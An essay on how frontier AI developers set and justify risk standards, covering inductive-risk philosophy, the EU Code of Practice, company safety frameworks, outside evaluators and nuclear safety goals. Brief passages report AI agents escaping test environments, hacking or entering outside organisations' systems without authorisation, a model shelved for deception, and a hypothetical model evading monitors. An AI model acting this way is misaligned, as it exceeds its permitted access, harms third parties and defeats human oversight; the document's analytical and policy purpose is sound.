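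In the early 1960s the philosopher Isaac Levi, unlike Jeffrey, agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but he thought that they have their own standards for doing so. In Henschen's account, Levi accused Rudner of confusing a decision about what to believe with a decision about how to act. A scientist who wants only the truth doesn't prefer one hypothesis to another and regards all errors as equally serious. Choosing a cut-off seems to make this impossible, because it trades one error against the other. Levi's solution was that a scientist whose result misses the cut-off should suspend judgement instead of concluding that there is no effect. Suspending judgement isn't an error, so the cut-off reflects only how cautious the scientist is in looking for the truth.

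This is a fairly convincing picture of some research. Henschen's example is the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Physicists had reason to be strict about evidence because a false discovery would have misdirected later research, and that reason doesn't depend on ethics or politics. Another philosopher, Torsten Wilholt, finds Levi's idea of purely truth-seeking decisions "exaggerated and unrealistic". Henschen partly agrees, but answers that the other considerations may be practical ones about research rather than value judgements.

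The most recent of the three objections is that scientists can accept hypotheses as long as they hedge them. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists who advise governments can weaken their claims until hardly any doubt remains. They might say that an outcome is consistent with current knowledge, or that a result holds if one accepts a certain rate of error. Douglas objects that somebody must still judge whether the hedge is accurate enough. Betz replies that a sufficiently modest statement can be as secure as "coal burns", which nobody needs ethics to accept.

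Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance for authors lists six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. As Betz reads it, authors who can't agree on a range should try to give an order of magnitude instead. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues against Betz that the panel still has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion for advisers, partly on the ground that they have to report their results in a particular form. OpenAI's risk categories are one such form, and when the evidence falls between "High" and "Critical", somebody has to choose which category to assign.

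### When the answer must be yes or no

None of these objections removes the value judgement from a release decision. Levi's objection helps least, because a developer can suspend belief about a model but can't avoid acting. Anthropic, for example, had to choose protections for Claude Opus 4 while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. Jeffrey recognised this difficulty and gave the example of a skater on a frozen lake. Someone who is 80% sure the ice will hold can bet accordingly, but can't skate on it with 80% of their weight. A developer has a little more room, since it can give a model to some customers and not to others, but it still faces a yes-or-no decision for each group.

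Jeffrey and Betz's argument is stronger when applied to the evaluators who test a model and write up the results. An evaluator can report a probability or, if it has none, list what the tests couldn't rule out. It can also state a conclusion conditionally, as in an example Henschen borrows from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Instead of giving the all-clear, seismologists who put the chance of a serious earthquake at 5% should tell residents to leave if being at home during an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad for them as leaving for a while. (By the formula above, M is then 19 times F, because people who leave before a real earthquake still suffer the harm of leaving.) Schurz was thinking of the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, after which a court convicted a group of experts over reassurances to the public. A higher court later acquitted all but one of them.

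An evaluator could likewise write that a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous is safe enough if a missed danger is less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone could check that statement without taking a position on ethics. But before a developer can rely on it to release the model, somebody has to assert that a missed danger is in fact less than 19 times as bad, and Betz would agree that this isn't a scientific finding. The imaginary "frank scientist" in his paper gives politicians a carefully hedged account of the possibilities and lets democratically legitimate decision-makers decide how much risk to take.

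### Benchmarks and definitions of intelligence

Researchers have applied these ideas to machine learning, where values can enter even earlier, in the choice of what to measure. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare benchmarks with IQ tests and argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another thick concept. Calling someone healthy describes their body and also means that they are in a good state, so people with different values may disagree about who counts as healthy.

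SuperGLUE, a test of language models, averages the scores on eight tasks to measure progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". Somebody had to choose those tasks, and a plain average treats them as equally important. HELM, a later benchmark, includes tasks such as detecting toxic language, reports many measures side by side, and presents the selection as a choice about what is socially important. Researchers also have to decide which real-world outcomes a test should predict. For example, a test of toxicity detection might follow the standards of one culture or allow for differences between countries. A popular benchmark can entrench these choices, because money and attention go to the kinds of model that do well on it.

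Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also invoke inductive risk, arguing that values should influence standards of evidence when errors would be especially harmful to society. Most of their examples, however, concern which abilities are worth measuring. Rudner would have put this among the weaker arguments, since an opponent can reply that choosing a subject comes before the science. That reply isn't very satisfying for benchmarks, because when the subject is "general understanding" or "dangerous capability", the choice of tasks determines what the score means, and a different selection could reverse the ranking of two models without any measurement error.

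The same problem affects definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the full range of human abilities. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes several. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A trading program with no body might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but would fail Wozniak's. Measuring the program better wouldn't settle whether it was AGI, because the definitions differ over which kinds of work matter.

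### From value judgement to accountability

Even if Rudner is right, it doesn't follow that anyone has to answer for the judgement. Someone who chooses a restaurant makes a value judgement by weighing price against taste, but doesn't have to justify it to anybody. To conclude that somebody must answer for a decision because it involves values, one needs a further premise about when one party may legitimately decide on behalf of others.

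Plausibly, anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk without their consent owes a justification to them or to a forum that acts for them. This principle applies to frontier AI because F and M fall on different people. F includes the developer's lost revenue and the losses of customers who have to wait, while M includes the harm to victims of an engineered epidemic, most of whom would never have used the model. The principle is much weaker for risks that customers knowingly accept. A programmer who knows that a coding assistant sometimes deletes files can make backups or buy a different product.

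The best case for leaving the values to experts starts with the pathologists, who had to decide about borderline growths because nobody else was at the microscope to do it. Douglas adds that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, so they shouldn't ignore the foreseeable consequences of a mistake. Experts also know which mistakes are likely and what would follow from them, and somebody who has worked through an epidemic may have a better idea of how bad another would be. These are good reasons to let experts exercise judgement, but not to make their judgement final. A virologist may know more than anybody about the chance of an outbreak without having any special authority on how many months of delay to a vaccine are worth accepting to reduce that chance.

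Betz argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should determine collective goals, and "not a handful of experts". He uses this principle to defend the ideal of keeping values out of science. But if his critics are right that scientists can't keep them out, the same principle implies that the remaining values should come from a legitimate institution or at least be open to its challenge. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly argue that if large corporations are the only ones promoting their vision of AGI, the question of whose values win becomes one of "power divorced from legitimacy".

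Philosophers still disagree about the role values should play in research. Stamenkovic (2024) observes a clear shift in the field towards giving values more influence over every phase of research. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, notes that much of the literature now asks whose values should count, but prefers to avoid that question by returning to Jeffrey's position, because letting values influence research conflicts with other principles of scientific ethics.

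Public authority has its own difficulties. Voters may know little about virology, and a government may want a powerful model for its own purposes. Companies also make many decisions about the safety of ordinary products without a vote on each one. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires less than public control of every threshold. The developer can choose first, as long as a forum can then demand reasons and the developer may face consequences. Which body should have the last word is a separate question. A developer could then keep its cut-off at 20%, but it would have to explain why missing a danger is only four times as bad as raising a false alarm.

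## Who sets the standard for frontier AI today

In the European Union, developers already have to justify their cut-offs for acceptable risk to a public authority. The AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm), but it doesn't specify how much of such a risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which fills in the Act's details, leaves each developer to choose its own level and defend it.

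### The EU's Code of Practice

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. Signing makes compliance easier to show but isn't conclusive evidence of it.

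Under Measure 4.1, the central provision, the developer defines tiers for each systemic risk. These are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. In biology, for example, a developer might define one tier for models that help trained virologists and a higher one for models that could guide a novice through the whole process. The developer must then describe and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. When it applies the tiers to a model, it must include a safety margin "appropriate" to the risk. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and repeat the assessment.

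These rules are detailed about procedure but contain almost nothing about how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could follow every step and accept very different amounts of risk, as long as both justified their methods. The word "appropriate" doesn't narrow the range much. The Code's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best, so industry practice is part of the benchmark for judging the industry. This can raise the benchmark as well as lower it, since a developer that keeps an old method after its rivals have adopted a better one will struggle to justify the old one as appropriate.

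The Code does take one value choice away from developers, because signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control over the model, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't decide that manipulation isn't worth testing for, as it could under a purely voluntary policy. Signatories must also define measurable tiers for these risks, whereas for other risks they can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

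Before releasing a model, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to give the reasons for release, including a detailed explanation of why the risks are acceptable and what margins remain. The developer must also describe how it made the decision and whether external evaluators or other outsiders influenced that decision. Elsewhere in the report, it must explain how it scored its tests, so the Office should learn of a rule such as counting refusals as correct answers.

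The most useful requirement in Measure 7.2 may be that the developer describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it respects security barriers, even though monitors can't reliably read its reasoning. One condition it might list is the discovery that the model evades monitors in ordinary use. If that happened, the developer would have to update the report, and it could hardly claim that the discovery made no difference. The developer writes the list itself and can keep it short, but it still has to commit in advance to what would undermine its verdict.

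Developers must give the AI Office the report by the time they put the model on the market. If the Office considers them to be acting in good faith, they can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as they send an interim version with their reasons for proceeding without delay. They can release the model without waiting for a reply. The Office is therefore not a licensing authority but a forum in Bovens's sense, which examines a decision the developer has already made.

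Measure 8.1 of the Code separates the people in a company who manage a risk from those who oversee that work, monitor it or provide assurance about it. A company can meet the requirement by, among other things, giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to a senior executive who has no responsibility for research or products. This separation is sensible, because a head of product who also monitored the risks might have to argue against their own launch. But the Code gives none of these roles an explicit power to stop a release, so developers choose who makes the final decision.

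Under Measure 10.1, developers must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the protections in general terms, but it doesn't have to give the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A developer could therefore make its standard explicit to the AI Office without making it public.

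### The AI Office's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. The developer risks a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt such a request.

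Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An implementing regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions by which the developer gives access.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with certain duties, add protections, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for ignoring a request, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If a developer offers during talks with the Commission to add protections against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

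Article 93 is also the closest the Act comes to a public standard for intervening. Before it requests extra protections, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level. This test has no numerical threshold, and it puts the burden of proof on the Commission, whereas a developer that follows the Code has to show that its own risks are acceptable. If the evidence were inconclusive, the developer's standard would probably prevail. For a restriction or a recall, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, which gives the Commission more discretion, at least on paper.

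The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions she described are mostly about procedure, and none is about why a developer accepts the amount of risk it does.

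The Office also faced a harder case. Earlier in the summer, some weeks before it sent those first requests, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had accessed three outside organisations' systems without authorisation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This is accountability on a small scale, because a forum received an explanation, found it inadequate and used its legal power to demand a better one.

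It isn't clear how far that power extends. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, developers alone decide how much risk to accept during testing, which is when these incidents happened. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident at Google, whose Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise.

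Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October, however, the known enforcement steps against frontier developers were requests for information. The Office also has few people for the technical work, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

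### Who decides inside the companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In May 2026, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which relates the company's practices to Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

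OpenAI's leadership decides when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The advisory group may disagree, but it has no veto. Within the company, only the board can overrule the leadership.

Anthropic has changed its arrangements several times. Under the policy in force in mid-2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is organised around Risk Reports, some of which go to external reviewers. GovAI explains that in these reports the company assesses both overall and marginal risk and gives its reasons for continuing. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors,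 must approve it.

This procedure allows Anthropic to declare that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still release a model, on the grounds that the model adds little to that risk. This is more candid than a single verdict of "safe enough", because readers can see which baseline the company used. Requiring approval from the Trust also seems right, because a company under commercial pressure will find a comparison with competitors the easiest argument to accept. However, the Trust is part of Anthropic's structure, and the people a mistake would harm have no say in it.

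In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Under the old rule, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a binary trigger, Anthropic had to halt the training of any model that crossed a set threshold unless it was sure the model was safe. An executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a serious argument, since a pause by one company might only hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic didn't need a regulator's permission to act on it. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated framework and an explanation of the changes within five business days, but not to wait for its consent.

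Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protections. The February 2025 version assigned approval of the company's response to suitable corporate bodies and named three internal councils as examples. It did not specify which council would decide or what would happen if two of them disagreed.

These internal standards can still stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks.

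Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer's own standard can constrain it. It is much weaker evidence that the standard is strict enough. OpenAI chose the standard, tested the model against it and decided what to do about the result. No outside body had to agree that GPT-6.1 Astra failed the standard or that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, met it.

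### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, published the most detailed comparison of these policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored 12 companies' frameworks on each. They gave their reasoning and quotations from the framework for each of the 780 scores, so that others could check the scoring.

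Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. The difference between the median and this hypothetical score was largest in governance, where they were 20% and 75%.

The scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, were all below 25%, partly because many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The researchers argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of protections implies how much risk it accepts. But outsiders can't examine that tolerance or notice when the company relaxes it.

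The frameworks were also vague about who decides. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". The researchers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, and it scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors.

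The researchers scored the companies' written frameworks, which may be better or worse than their practice, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. They based the criteria on an earlier proposal that three of them had helped to write. A score of 34% therefore measures how closely a framework matches SaferAI's idea of good risk management, and it depends on weights that somebody had to choose. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed. The findings about vague wording depend least on the weights, because anyone can check them against the quotations.

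### Laws in the American states

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and to follow that framework. California was the first American state to regulate frontier developers in this way, and New York and Illinois followed.

The law settles part of the standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The legislature thus chose how severe a harm must be for the law to cover it, but left each developer to decide in its own framework how likely that harm may become before the developer has to hold a model back.

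A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A law like this makes companies' promises more credible, but it gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A statement that a company "may consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause when a test score exceeds 80%.

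New York came closer to setting its own standard. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts regularly apply it in negligence cases. A court could have found a developer's acceptance criterion too lax even if the developer had followed it perfectly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Some proposals in the US Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models.

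### Checks by outsiders

External evaluators used to test frontier models mostly from outside AI companies, and often in a hurry. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with Astra. Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

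Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access well but its authority less well, because a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only report what it finds. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so METR's reporting may still be a form of accountability, and an evaluator is considerably more useful if the company can't silence it. But Anthropic granted the access and could presumably end it.

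OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most when the finding concerns a model about to be released, because the criticism may then come too late to influence the release.

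Each of the four also works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, and that scope could matter more than the redactions. An assessor who has agreed to test whether the monitoring software works can report that it catches 90% of attacks, but may have neither the remit nor any special authority to decide whether 90% is enough. The EU may adopt something similar, since the AI Office has used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to invite experts to advise it on "embedded evaluations".

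The UK's AI Security Institute published a different kind of check on 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers practise attacks. The institute had hardened this one and planted no deliberate way in. Both Astra models broke into it without help in every run they completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

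The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. This is valuable confirmation, from a government body that doesn't sell the models, of the measurement and of how OpenAI applied its threshold. But OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical". The test was also run with the safeguards off, so it couldn't show whether they reduce the risk enough to justify a release. That was the more contentious part of OpenAI's verdict, and OpenAI still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

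Even this kind of check depends on access to the model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before releasing it, so the company acted on its own safety claim before the institute could test it.

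## Stating the standard in public

Developers publish a good deal about how they judge their models, but the standards they publish aren't necessarily explicit. For example, OpenAI's 31% threshold for the virology test comes from experts' scores. Justifying that threshold would require connecting it to harm, perhaps by arguing that people who score below it usually fail to grow a dangerous virus and people who score above it often succeed. OpenAI also publishes its rule for scoring refusals, but readers have to work out for themselves that the rule is a normative choice as well as a technical one.

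A developer can also make a standard vaguer without announcing it. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that could speed up research and development, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. A later version refers to "historical rates" without giving a figure. Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision*, a study of changes to such frameworks, that the company nevertheless announced it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

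### The American nuclear safety goals

Nuclear regulators spent decades approving reactors without an explicit standard. A 1954 law required the American regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define the term. Engineers listed possible accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, the regulators didn't directly address how safe was safe enough, or quantify the risk they were implicitly accepting. They had no method for quantifying that risk until 1975.

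After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC state its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety produced trial goals the next year. For each type of risk, it proposed an upper limit and a lower level to aim for. It also suggested that operators spend up to $1 million on further improvements to avert one delayed death from cancer, and up to $5 million to avert one early death. The goals gave more weight to one accident that killed many people than to the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. The NRC history describes setting such limits as a "predominantly social and political task".

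The NRC then held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics, published a draft for comment in 1982, and tried out a revised version for two years. The final policy of August 1986 states two goals in words. Individuals should bear no significant additional risk from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, without adding significantly to society's other risks. Two numbers support these goals:

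- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident shouldn't exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant shouldn't exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If other accidents killed five people in 10,000 each year, for example, the plant could add a yearly risk of at most one in two million. The NRC chose 0.1% because it considered that ratio low enough for people living or working nearby to have no special concern about the plant. It added that a higher ratio wouldn't necessarily mean a significant risk. It applied the limit for prompt death within one mile because people there run the greatest risk, and the limit for cancer within ten miles because most of the significant exposure to radiation would occur there. Earlier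 drafts had used 50 miles for cancer, which would have made the limit easier to meet, because people farther from a reactor run less risk and would have lowered the average.

This is a good example of an explicit standard. Someone who thinks 0.1% is too high knows what to argue against and which reasons to answer. The document also shows that the commissioners didn't agree on everything, because James Asselstine and Fredrick Bernthal concurred in the policy but added their own views.

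The NRC was less successful with a further guideline, that a reactor should have a "large release" of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The policy didn't define "large", and the staff struggled for years to produce a practical definition. An AI company's promise to keep the probability of "severe" harm low would be similarly unclear unless the company defined "severe".

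The 1983 version also left out sabotage, because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. That omission would matter much more for AI, since many of the gravest dangers involve deliberate misuse. Limits like the NRC's are easier to apply to accidents than to terrorist attacks, because engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail.

### Tolerable and acceptable risk in Britain

In Britain the demand for a public standard came from an inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. Some experts thought that people couldn't understand the figures, or that publishing them would only provoke objections. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988,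 invited comments and published all of them. A second inquiry examined the document closely, and a revised edition followed in 1992.

HSE held that experts can advise on a risk, but that those exposed to it should have the last word on whether to tolerate it. It also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it pretty much as it is, and tolerate one when they live with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. A frontier developer that calls its remaining risk "acceptable" may mean either.

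The distinction produces three zones. Above an upper limit, a risk is intolerable and the operator can't ordinarily justify it. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable and the regulator need not ask for improvements. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the British nuclear limits for a member of the public are yearly risks of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million. For comparison, HSE put the yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about one in a million, and the risk in the most dangerous mining jobs at about one in 1,000. It also warned that people may reasonably feel differently about two hazards with the same risk of death, particularly if one is radiation.

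Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means paying for a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The closer the risk is to the upper limit, the more the operator must be willing to spend to reduce it. If a precaution would prevent £1 million of harm, the operator can't refuse it merely because it costs £1.1 million. It is harder to tell whether £5 million would be grossly disproportionate. Guidance from HSE (2025) doesn't define "gross", though it suggests looking at what operators have done in comparable circumstances.

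ALARP therefore leaves much to judgement. But it makes clear which side to favour when costs and benefits are close, and it requires the operator to justify not spending more. A reader learns less from a statement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

### Numbers, duties and comparisons

The form of a standard can matter as much as its strictness. If a model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of a cyberattack costing $10 billion, the expected damage is $1 million a year. Better monitoring would halve the risk, preventing $500,000 of expected damage a year, but it would cost $2 million a year.

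| Standard | Must the developer buy the monitoring? |
|---|---|
| Keep the yearly chance below one in 1,000 | No, because it is already lower |
| Reduce risk as far as possible | Yes, whatever the cost |
| Reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Only if four times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate |
| Be no riskier than a rival model with a chance of one in 5,000 | No, because the rival is riskier |

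Numerical limits are the easiest to check if someone can estimate the risk, but they give a developer no reason to improve after meeting them. The British system deals with this by combining limits with ALARP.

A duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" sounds stricter than ALARP but can make the real standard harder to see. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act applied this duty to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called the requirement unworkable, partly because of experience with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let device manufacturers take costs into account, and the standards body then clarified that European rules did not allow economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices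 reported that it was no longer clear when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put any cost analysis in a separate document.

Consultants' advice doesn't prove what manufacturers did, but no company can spend without limit on safety, so a rule that forbids weighing costs encourages companies to weigh them out of public view. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits. They also wanted regulators and affected people to help decide which risks were acceptable.

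The final Act mixes the two approaches. Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It requires the developer to eliminate or reduce them through design as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify what level is acceptable or who judges. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting such terms using proportionality and ALARP, which would at least give companies a known method. For frontier models, Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice likewise leaves developers to define and justify their own criteria.

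The most familiar kind of standard in frontier AI compares a model with an existing product. The nuclear version was more demanding because it compared nuclear power with a different way of generating electricity. The NRC's advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity, they proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed deaths from cancer, the bottom of the coal range, and a goal of fewer than two. Comparing one frontier model with another is more like comparing two neighboring reactors, which could both pass even if both were dangerous.

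### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider whether AI companies should have risk thresholds like those in the nuclear industry. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might, for example, set the maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do.

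One argument for such thresholds is that they make motivated reasoning harder. A company that sets its limit before testing an expensive model can't easily adjust that limit afterwards to fit the risk it finds. Thresholds also give the company a reason to act on its risk estimates, help it spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and bring its conduct closer to society's concerns. A company with a limit on harm can change its methods when better safeguards appear, whereas a rule that names particular safeguards may lock in poor ones.

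The arguments against are that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, people can use the same general-purpose model for both good and harm, companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, and someone would have to make difficult ethical trade-offs. These include how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of this.

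The need for ethical trade-offs seems the weakest of these arguments, because a company that releases a model has made such trade-offs whether or not it writes them down. The unreliability of the estimates is a much more serious problem, because a limit of one in a million looks exact and may give people confidence in an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The NRC's experience suggests a way to deal with false precision. In 1990 it decided that the uncertainties were still too great to use its numerical objectives as licensing requirements. Instead, its staff used the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. Earlier, during the two-year trial, the NRC had compared some of its past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, though that finding depended on how the reviewers applied the goals and treated uncertainty. AI regulators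 could likewise test a draft threshold on models already on the market, to see where it gives absurd or ambiguous results before anybody has to rely on it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a similarly indirect use. A company would first set a risk threshold, then map how a model could lead to harm, estimate which abilities would push the risk over the threshold, and choose safeguards to keep the risk below it. Those abilities would become its capability thresholds, and it would rely mainly on them in everyday decisions. The virology threshold, for example, would follow from an estimate of how many more people could start an epidemic with the model's help, and critics could challenge that estimate.

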